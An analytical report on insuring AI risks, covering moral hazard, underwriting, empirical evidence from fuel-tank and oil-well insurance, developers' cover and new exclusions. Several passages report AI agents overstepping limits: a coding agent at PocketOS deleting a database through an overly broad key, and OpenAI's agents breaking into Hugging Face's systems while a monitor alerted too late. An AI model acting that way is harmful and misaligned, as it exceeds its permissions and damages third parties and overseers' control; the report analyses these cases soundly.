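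An insurer could discourage AI developers from looking for problems. A record that a model failed a safety test could be the strongest evidence against its developer, so a cautious insurer might prefer that lawyers commission the tests or that nobody write down the results. Transparency laws weaken this incentive, because a company gains less from keeping a secret about something it must disclose anyway. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Trout supports the law, as do Schwarcz and Wolff.

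### What an underwriter can learn about an AI system

An insurer that covers a deployer usually starts with very little information about its AI use. According to CSIS, insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether their claimed controls exist. Some insurers now ask customers directly. Beazley's underwriters, for example, ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

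The PocketOS accident suggests that such questions would miss some risks. The company could have truthfully reported its coding agent's safety rules, but finding the overly broad digital key that the agent used might have required a scan of the company's keys. Like multi-factor authentication, limits on an agent's credentials and delays on deletion are cheap to check, and an insurer can require them without calculating exactly how much they help. Trout suggests also requiring protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

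Schwarcz and Wolff think that assessing AI systems will be even harder than assessing ordinary computer networks, and that most insurers lack the experts to do it. Trout replies that testing an AI model is at least cheap. Testers can attack a live model thousands of times, a practice known as red-teaming, whereas nobody can deliberately cause an accident at a real nuclear plant. Testing works best for narrow tasks. Munich Re, for example, evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. A general-purpose model has far more ways to fail, and its developer may update it during the policy year.

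| What the insurer wants to know | Evidence it could get | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Tests of the model | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out, or that an update adds |
| Whether its safeguards work | Attempts to get round them | Methods that attackers invent later |
| Who uses it | Access rules and a sample of accounts | Misuse by approved users |
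| How well the developer monitors it | Logs, interviews and drills | How staff respond in a real emergency |
| What the developer has held back | Mainly what the developer reports | Almost anything the developer leaves out |

The existence of a safeguard is weak evidence that it works. For example, OpenAI could have reported on a questionnaire that it had a monitoring tool, even though the tool raised the alarm about the Hugging Face break-in too late to stop it. An insurer would have learned more from a surprise drill that measured how long an alert took.

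Restricted release removes some of the insurer's best evidence. Anyone can test a public model, but if a developer limits a model to a few approved users or its own staff, outsiders need its permission to test it. The insurer may also have no claims to learn from, and it can't tell whether that is because the restriction works or because the model was never very dangerous. If insurers offered a discount for withholding a capability, a developer could claim it for a capability it had never managed to build. To price a restriction, an insurer would need access to the withheld model, but the developer has commercial and security reasons to refuse.

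### Standards, verifiers and incident reports

CSIS thinks that insurers' lack of information is the main obstacle to insuring AI, and that removing it would make the other obstacles easier to remove. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify what customers told insurers. For AI, it recommends standards that an auditor can check, government licences for independent verifiers, and an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

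A standard specifies what the insurer should look for, and a verifier checks whether a particular company meets it. With both, insurers could make a serious precaution a condition of cover, even if they couldn't price it. A verifier could also examine a restricted model under a confidentiality agreement and give the insurer only its conclusions. But if developers choose and pay the verifier, it will be under pressure to be lenient, just as cyber insurers were under pressure to keep their questionnaires short. Licensing verifiers might help, if the government is willing to withdraw the licence of one that passes everyone.

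Incident data would help insurers estimate how often accidents happen and how much they cost. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) argues that disclosure rules could extend the range of AI risks that insurers can price, although past harms will often be a weak guide to a technology that changes this fast. The rules would also need to cover how many systems were in use, because insurers can't estimate a probability from a count of accidents alone. To find out which precautions work, insurers would need to know which ones were in place, both where accidents happened and where they didn't.

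Data on breached companies alone can't show whether a precaution helps. In a survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, IBM found in 2025 that 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. If 97% of the other companies lacked them too, the figure would be no evidence that access controls prevent breaches.

Incident databases will miss some AI harms. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company may not know that an attacker used an AI tool to write the software that broke into its network. They expect much better data on visible accidents, such as self-driving car crashes. So insurers may learn to price a robotaxi company's precautions long before they can price a developer's safeguards against misuse.

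Mandatory reports could also be less informative because lawyers limit what companies write down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting a company's work in responding to a cyberattack from use in court, whether or not a lawyer directs it, and in return requiring the company to disclose specific evidence about what happened. The same arrangement could suit AI incidents, since engineers could investigate frankly and insurers would get facts they can use.

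### Pricing by scale

Trout argues that crude premiums can reduce harm even if insurers never learn to price safeguards. A premium that rises with the scale of a company's operations makes expansion more expensive, so the company does less of the risky activity, though it has no more reason to do it carefully. In the earlier AI agent example, $100,000 of care cuts the chance of a $10 million accident from 5% to 2%, so a careful deployment costs society $300,000 on average and a careless one $500,000. The table shows when pricing by scale helps, assuming strict liability and risk-neutral companies.

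| Company and insurance | Does it take care? | Deploys the agent if it would earn more than |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million in assets, no insurance | No | $50,000 |
| $1 million in assets, full cover priced by scale | No | $500,000 |
| Able to pay for the accident, no insurance | Yes | $300,000 |
| Able to pay for the accident, full cover priced by scale | No | $500,000 |
| Either company, full cover, insurer sees the care taken | Yes | $300,000 |

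Without insurance, the small company deploys an agent that earns $60,000 and causes $500,000 of expected harm. A premium of $500,000 per deployment prevents this, but it also prevents some deployments that would be worthwhile with proper care. For the company that could pay for the harm, the crude premium is worse than no insurance, because the company deploys too rarely and stops taking care when it does deploy. Trout's argument is therefore strongest for companies that would otherwise ignore most of the harm. However, the small company, like other judgment-proof companies, would not buy this policy voluntarily.

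The argument also depends on a good measure of scale. The number of deployments works well if each carries a similar risk, as might be true of customer-service agents. Revenue, which cyber insurers use, is a poor measure of the risk of catastrophic misuse. A small developer whose model could help someone build a weapon would pay a much lower premium than a large developer that sells a harmless writing assistant. A developer that withheld a dangerous but unprofitable capability would get no reduction in its premium.

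## What happened to accidents when other hazards were insured

In theory, insurance can make accidents either more or less common, so evidence from hazards that people have insured for decades matters. Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones is not enough, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. For example, banks that joined the Kansas deposit insurance scheme failed more often than banks that stayed out, but Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, note that nobody can tell whether insurance made the members reckless or the scheme attracted reckless banks. The best studies avoid this problem by examining changes in the law that forced people to insure or to insure on different terms.

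### Compulsory car insurance

Most American states made car insurance compulsory after 1970. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used these laws to test whether drivers take less care once insured. They followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. They used only the changes in insurance that the laws caused, because dangerous roads might lead more people to insure.

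In the 2003 working-paper version, Cohen and Dehejia found that the laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Each one-point fall in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%. The margin of error is wide, from just above zero to about 4%.

The main weakness is that the laws themselves had no clear effect on deaths. If they cut uninsured driving by 2.4 percentage points and each point of reduction raises deaths by 2%, deaths should have risen by about 5%. The 2% estimate rests on the 489 observations (each covering one state in one year) with figures on uninsured drivers. In a larger set of 803 observations, deaths hardly changed when a state made insurance compulsory. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who kept driving uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. That could hide some moral hazard, but it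 doesn't explain why the two sets of data give different results.

The theory would predict moral hazard here, because many uninsured drivers have few assets to protect and the price of a policy hardly depends on how they drive. A later study, *On the Road Again*, looked at the minimum cover that states required between 1982 and 2006 and found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum. This fits Trout's view that moral hazard grows with the policy limit, although states that raised their minimums may have differed in other ways.

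Some states also adopted no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries, whoever caused the crash, and victims can sue only if their injuries are serious enough. This reduces drivers' liability, so its effect on deaths is evidence of whether liability makes people drive carefully. Cohen and Dehejia recount that Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault laws increased deaths, Paul Zador and Adrian Lund found the opposite in 1986 when they added more years of data, and two other teams found no significant effect. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, and none of these studies separated the two changes. When Cohen and Dehejia did, they found that limiting liability raised deaths by about 6%. But the effect was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when they looked only at the few years around each new law.

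If the 6% figure is right, legal liability changes how people drive even though careless drivers already risk their own lives. An AI company's managers don't risk their lives when their product harms a stranger, so liability may matter more to them.

Car insurers can also reduce moral hazard by monitoring how people drive. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that offered to track customers' driving for a short time and give safer drivers a discount. Those who accepted became about 30% safer while they were monitored. The study's main weakness is that these drivers were volunteers, and safer drivers were more likely to sign up. People who refuse monitoring might respond less, or might have more room to improve.

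### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Michigan provides the clearest evidence on risk-based premiums. Most petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can rust and leak into drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to have $1 million of cover for each leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged about $100 a year for each tank regardless of its condition and got most of their money from fuel taxes.

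By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. Owners in all three states therefore had similar cover throughout, but the price began to depend on the risk only in Michigan.

Yin and colleagues report that one private insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting. Owners could therefore tell from the prices which tank was the better buy, even if they knew nothing about corrosion.

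| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were also forcing owners to upgrade their tanks. But Michigan's leak rate fell further than Illinois's, by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

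That estimate assumes that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open. At these sites, the number of tanks more than 20 years old did not change in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from sites that closed. Michigan's owners did not close more sites overall, but those they closed had been more likely to leak. Risk-based premiums therefore led owners to take more care and to give up some of their riskiest activity.

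Private insurers may also have been stricter than the state funds, since they could decline to cover an old steel tank. The funds were supposed to require owners to meet federal technical standards, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not always withhold payment from owners who failed to meet them, because getting the fuel out of the ground was more important to the states than punishing the owner.

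Michigan's owners might have hidden some leaks because reporting one would raise their premiums by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because hiding a leak could bring a fine of $11,000 a day and a buyer would normally test the site before purchasing it. A more serious weakness is that only one state changed its system, so something else peculiar to Michigan might explain part of the result. Yin and colleagues asked other researchers to repeat the study elsewhere. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) provide some support for the result. They argue that insurance can work where fines fail because small firms escape the fines through bankruptcy. According to Boomhower, their data show fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private cover.

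### Oil and gas wells in Texas

The Michigan study compares two kinds of insurance, while *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) examines what happened when firms without cover had to get it. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement to protect the groundwater. An owner that goes bankrupt first leaves an "orphan" well for the state to plug. Texas had thousands of small producers, and bankruptcy often let them escape their obligations. An earlier version of the study in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015) reports that Texas collected only about a third of the penalties it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, mostly because the firms had gone out of business and had no assets.

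In June 2001 the Texas legislature voted to require every producer to have a bond. Until then, a firm with a clean record could pay a $100 fee instead, and most did. Nearly all the bonds were surety bonds, in which an insurer promises to pay the state if the producer leaves environmental damage behind. The insurer then tries to recover the money from the producer. Unlike with liability insurance, the producer still owes the full amount, so it has less reason to become careless.

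A $25,000 bond covered up to ten wells. It typically cost $250 to $625 a year, or 1% to 2.5% of its value, but a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay more than $2,500 and might also have to put up collateral. Firms had to comply when they next renewed their operating licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. They could not choose the month, so Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one.

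Many small producers left the industry. The table's figures come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, and each year runs from March to February.

| Producers by size | Share leaving in 2001 | Share leaving in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

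After allowing for oil prices and the time of year, Boomhower estimates that the bond requirement raised the share of firms leaving by about five to seven percentage points. Output among the smallest 80% of the remaining firms fell by about 5%. Larger producers with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

Environmental damage also fell. Firms leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about 3 a month after it. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) found that this drop came from small drillers, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this, since large drillers could already pay for the damage they caused.

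Some of the improvement came from firms with worse records leaving. In the 2015 version, Boomhower found that firms that left had committed 42% more violations per well than those that stayed. But violations also fell by about 16% among the firms that stayed, compared with 19% for the whole industry, so better behaviour probably explains most of the drop.

These environmental results are less certain than the results on firms leaving. Accidents are too rare to compare month by month, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and other things may have changed in that time. In the 2015 version, blowouts (losses of control over the pressure in a well) fell by 44%, with no similar sudden drop in Louisiana. But the fall began around the time the law passed, months before any firm needed the new bond. Firms may have been improving their records to get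 a better price, or the timing may be a coincidence. A blowout can also cost tens of millions of dollars, while the largest bond a producer needed was typically $250,000, so the bonds made producers face very little of that cost.

Firms that left in 2002 transferred about 88% of their leases to other operators. If the new owners also failed to plug their wells, Texas may have delayed some orphan wells rather than prevented them. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) describes newer research by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman into how such transfers affect production and environmental clean-up.

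### Pollution in China and simulated floods

The evidence on pollution insurance in China is mixed. Chen and colleagues (2022) found signs of moral hazard among insured firms, but Shi and colleagues (2023) did not clearly confirm them. Chinese policies cover many kinds of pollution from many kinds of factory, so the insurance's effect is harder to identify than it was with petrol tanks.

*Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance* (Mol and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants had to insure a virtual house against floods and could spend money on reducing flood damage, which is self-insurance. Insurance led them to spend less when the chance of a flood was 15%, but not when it was 3%. A premium discount led them to spend more. The lack of moral hazard at 3% is encouraging for rare disasters. However, the participants were protecting their own virtual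 property, and a company whose product might harm strangers could respond differently.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in four ways that the theory suggests should matter.

| Insured hazard | Did premiums follow precautions? | Could the insured have paid without cover? | How common were accidents? | Who suffered the loss? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, compulsory insurance | Partly, through past claims | Often not | Crashes common, deaths rare | The driver and others | Probably more deaths |
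| Cars, monitored drivers | Yes | Probably mixed | Crashes common | The driver and others | About 30% safer while monitored |
| Fuel tanks, Michigan | Yes, through the tank's age and design | Small stations often could not | Common | The owner and neighbours | Leaks fell by over 20% more than in nearby states |
| Oil and gas wells, Texas | Partly, through the firm's record and finances | Many small firms could not | Violations common, blowouts rare | Mostly neighbours and the state | Violations fell by about 23% |
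| Floods, laboratory | Only in versions with a discount | The loss was their own | 3% or 15% chance | The insured | Moral hazard only at 15% |

How insurance is priced seems to matter most. Accidents became less common in Michigan, in Texas and among monitored drivers, where people could lower their premiums by being safer. Michigan is the best test, because owners there had to be insured both before and after the change. Cyber insurance fits this pattern, since its premiums mostly didn't depend on precautions and it did little to improve security.

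Whether people could pay for an accident without insurance also matters, but its effect depends on how the insurance is priced. Neither the Texas producers nor the previously uninsured drivers had enough assets to pay for a bad accident. The producers had to satisfy an insurer that looked at their finances and record and could demand its money back. The drivers got a policy that paid for their mistakes, at a price only loosely tied to how they drove. Compulsory cover seems to have made the producers safer and the drivers more dangerous.

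The other two features are harder to judge. Every study outside the laboratory involves harm to third parties, so none offers a good comparison with harm that falls only on the insured. The flood experiments vary the frequency of losses, but they measure spending that reduces the size of a loss, not spending that makes a loss less likely. In the theory, the probability of a loss affects those two kinds of spending quite differently.

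### Deployers and developers

The Michigan study is most relevant to companies that deploy AI agents, because there are many of them, they often use similar tools, and some of the main causes of accidents are easy to recognise. An insurer could charge more for an overly broad digital key, like the one in the PocketOS accident, much as it could for an old steel tank.

Insurers could also help by reviewing an agent's activity logs throughout the year, much as a car insurer tracks driving, and charging a deployer less if its agents stay within their permissions. The 30% figure doesn't show how large the effect would be, because the deployer pays the premium, not the agent. The deployer would have to notice the price and change how its staff set up and supervise the agent.

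The Texas study is the closest match for AI developers. It suggests that requiring financial assurance would most change the behavior of small developers that could not pay for the harm they might cause. Some would leave the market, and larger companies might take over their business. That would reduce harm only if the larger companies were safer, as they were in Texas. The largest fifth of Texas producers hardly changed, and the largest AI developers resemble them, at least for accidents the developers could pay for.

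A large developer might get around such a rule by transferring a risky model to a smaller company with few assets, just as oil producers in Texas can transfer their wells. This could work if the law measures only the assets of the company that runs the model. Boomhower cites research by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who argued in 1990 that the number of small firms in dangerous American industries grew in the 1970s as courts and regulators more aggressively pursued slow-acting hazards, such as chemicals that cause cancer.

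Both studies provide some evidence that insurance can lead companies to stop an activity entirely. Michigan's owners closed leaky sites, and some Texas producers shut down. But these were mostly marginal businesses, where an extra few thousand dollars a year could change the decision. It would take a much larger premium to make an AI developer withhold a capability that would earn it billions. The owners and producers were also required to get cover, so these results provide little evidence about voluntary insurance.

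None of these hazards involves a loss comparable to a catastrophic AI accident. The average fuel leak cost about $125,000 to clean up, so a $20 billion accident would equal 160,000 leaks, or about 25 years of leaks across the United States at the rate the government estimated in 2010. Insurers could pay for a bad year of leaks with premiums from thousands of other stations, but they could not do this if one AI model harmed people everywhere at once. Unlike tank leaks, AI harms can also come from people who look for ways around safeguards.

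Researchers and insurers also have less evidence about whether insurance prevents large losses, because such losses are rare. Michigan had about 26,000 sites, so the drop in its leak rate meant around 400 fewer leaks a year, which is easy to see in the data. Suppose that ten AI developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and that insurance cuts this to 0.8%. Over 50 years, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from five to four, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from chance. Nuclear power, the nearest precedent for losses on this scale, has also had too few major accidents to compare.

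Trout argues that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm when accidents are catastrophic and hurt bystanders, and much less when risks are small. The improvements in Michigan and Texas involved small, frequent accidents, so insurance may do more good with such risks than he expects, particularly when the insured firms are small. These studies can't show whether insurance would do even more good against catastrophes.

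## How much cover AI developers and deployers have

Michigan's tank owners had $1 million of cover for leaks that cost about $125,000 on average to clean up. The largest AI developers, by contrast, face some claims several times larger than their reported cover. Companies that deploy AI may have more cover than they realize, under general policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind.

### What developers have

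OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, bought through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites another person familiar with the policy, who said the amount was much smaller. The sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from lawsuits already under way.

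Anthropic has already faced a claim on this scale. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over copyright, which EconoFact calls the largest copyright settlement in history. Semafor reports that some of the money was to come from Anthropic's own funds, which is a form of retention, and Sellers confirms from the company's prospectus that insurance did not pay for all of it. CSIS reports that Anthropic has also considered using investors' money for future settlements, which would be retention too.

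Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus, the *S-1*, that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might lack the expertise, as well as the money, to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. The copyright settlement is better evidence because it was an actual loss that insurance did not fully cover.

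CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored setting up captives. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive may struggle to buy reinsurance for AI risks, because reinsurers have the same worries as other insurers. Without reinsurance, the developer has as much reason to be careful as if it had no insurance.

Suppose a developer that can pay its debts has exactly $300 million of cover. The table shows what it would gain each year by cutting the probability of a covered loss by one percentage point.

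| Size of the loss | Share the insurer pays | Gain with no insurance, or with a risk-based premium | Gain with a fixed premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | $1 million | $0 |
| $1.5 billion | 20% | $15 million | $12 million |
| $20 billion | 1.5% | $200 million | $197 million |

Moral hazard could be serious for the $100 million lawsuit, but for the $20 billion accident it removes at most 1.5% of the incentive to take care. The insurer's influence is just as limited. Even if it observed every precaution, it could cut the premium by at most $3 million for a measure worth $200 million to the developer. The policy would add little more to the incentive of a developer with only $5 billion in assets, whose gain from the measure would rise from $50 million to $53 million.

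An insurer could also require a precaution as a condition of cover. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and a company with that much can easily do without a $300 million policy. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise at least another $56 billion before fees.

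### What developers owe under contracts and the law

Contracts with customers probably weaken developers' incentives to prevent harm more than insurance does. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other providers offer similar terms. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $10 million because of a fault in the model could recover at most 2% of its loss. The developer would then have little reason to prevent such losses apart from the fear of losing customers. According to CSIS's sources, even large companies say they accept terms from model providers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few providers.

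The cap also limits what the customer's insurer can recover from the developer. After paying a claim, an insurer can normally sue whoever caused the loss, but it takes over only the rights its customer had. In this example, it could recover no more than $200,000.

Intellectual property is an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights, and Sellers reports that Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities in its prospectus. CSIS notes that these promises do not cover physical injury, discrimination, defamation or AI-driven cyberattacks.

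A contract can't limit claims by people who aren't party to it. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million of computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account. Without a contract or a settlement, what a developer owes its victims depends on the law.

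California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that the company could have foreseen the result, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Foreseeability is central to negligence, so if the court agrees with the state, developers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted what a model did during a test.

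Insurance might pay nothing towards a judgment in such a case, however high the policy limit. Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution when the state attorney general sues under California's unfair competition law. To the extent that the suit relies on that law, OpenAI would have to pay any such sums itself, which would preserve its incentive to prevent another attack.

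The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds makers strictly liable for harm from defects. Contracts can't limit this liability, and the directive sets no maximum amount.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. PocketOS could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database. A maker can also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defense. AI developers may often use this defense, since they do not fully understand how their models work. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who expects little change because the new directive keeps the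 limitations that made the 1985 version largely ineffective.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and show that a careless company's AI had caused their loss. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so businesses, and individuals with other kinds of loss, must mostly rely on national law.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

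General liability insurance pays when a business injures people or damages their property. Most policies don't mention AI, so insurers have covered AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Silent cover does not guarantee payment, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the wording could lead to disputed claims under several kinds of policy.

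Silent cover seems to be much larger than explicit AI cover. CSIS cites a July 2026 estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits from drawing attention to silent exposure, but the estimate is plausible because explicit policies are new and small.

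The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, includes a description of them from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
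| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a company's products and finished work |

ISO's definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can produce text, images or computer code. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover over an allegation that turned out to be false. ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

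The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to, so this figure is not the share of deployers who have lost cover. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Jergler quotes the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin, who says it is too early to know what each insurer will do. Policy renewals over the next year should provide better evidence. Insurers can also cover AI losses but cap what they pay for them at a small part of the policy's overall limit.

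A table reproduced by CSIS compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are available, 9 are limited and 90 are excluded. This much-quoted count also makes cover look scarcer than it is, because nobody expects one type of insurance to cover every kind of loss. For example, cover for discrimination by an AI hiring tool is available under employment policies, so an employer with that cover loses nothing if its cyber policy excludes the same risk. The table does show real gaps, including some risks that all eight types exclude.

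Specialist insurers are trying to fill the gaps:

| Insurer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model whose accuracy or error rate is worse than the target in the policy |
| Armilla | False or inaccurate output, poor performance and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million |
| AIUC | AI risks up to $50 million for each customer, including the voice company ElevenLabs |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium and large companies over their use of generative AI |
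| AXA XL | Some AI losses under a cyber policy, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

A limit of $25 million to $50 million would be ample for a company the size of PocketOS but could be far too low for a hospital chain. AXA XL's cover also excludes companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT, and many businesses use AI this way. An insurer can learn more about a model from a customer that controls it.

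### Why insurers hold back

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, assessed whether generative AI is insurable for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. They applied nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Some concern whether an insurer can calculate a price, and others concern whether the market and the law can support the cover. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three criteria, raised significant problems on five and passed one. Its detailed account names the failures as the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. (Its summary lists the frequency of losses instead of the average loss.)

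CSIS uses four cases to show that there is no stable average loss: 812 Canadian dollars for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who faked its executives with AI, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. CSIS attributes them all to AI confidently producing false content, but Arup was defrauded and Anthropic's case was about copyright. An average across such different events would be of little use. An insurer that covers only customer-service chatbots needs to know only what their mistakes cost, which may be why specialist insurers start with narrow products.

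Insurers' lack of information about AI risk is harder to avoid. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, most answers rested on opinion instead of data. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate the most advanced models, partly because the public tests have become too easy.

More than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in the Geneva Association's survey said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. However, an extra 10% may be far too little if many customers could suffer losses at the same time.

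Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will pay more than about $130 million only once in a thousand years. Now suppose every accident comes from a fault in one model that all the deployers use. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

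The insurer needs enough capital to survive a year with $10 billion in claims. If capital costs it 5% a year, holding that $10 billion adds $500 million to the $100 million of expected annual claims, so the premium is about six times the expected loss. Even if only a tenth of each deployer's risk came from the shared model, a $10 billion year would still happen about once in a thousand years. LawAI makes the more general point that volatile losses force insurers to hold more capital, and that capital limits how much risk they can take.

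CSIS probably overstates the difference between AI and cyber insurance when it says that losses hitting many customers at once are a much bigger problem for AI. Its reason is that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But NotPetya spread around the world in 2017, and CSIS itself cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one fault in ordinary software affected many companies at once. A faulty model also wouldn't harm all its users equally, since a mistake in medical diagnosis doesn't matter to a law firm. Insurers can reduce the risk by spreading their customers across several models, or by limiting what they pay in total for any one fault. But only a few companies make the leading models, so spreading customers can't remove the risk.

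### How unpriced cover affects deployers

Silent cover is the clearest case of moral hazard in AI insurance, because the premium stays the same whether or not a company uses AI. In the earlier example, spending $100,000 on care cuts the chance that an AI agent causes $10 million of harm from 5% to 2%. The next table compares a deployer that could pay for the harm with one that has only $1 million. It assumes strict liability, risk-neutral companies and a policy that would cover the whole loss.

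| Cover for the agent | Deployer that could pay $10 million | Deployer with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, certain to pay | No care; deploys if it would earn anything | No care; deploys if it would earn anything |
| Silent, with an even chance of paying | Takes care; deploys if it would earn over $200,000 | No care; deploys if it would earn over $25,000 |
| None, because of an exclusion | Takes care; deploys if it would earn over $300,000 | No care; deploys if it would earn over $50,000 |
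| Specialist policy that sees and prices care | Takes care; deploys if it would earn over $300,000 | Takes care; deploys if it would earn over $300,000 |

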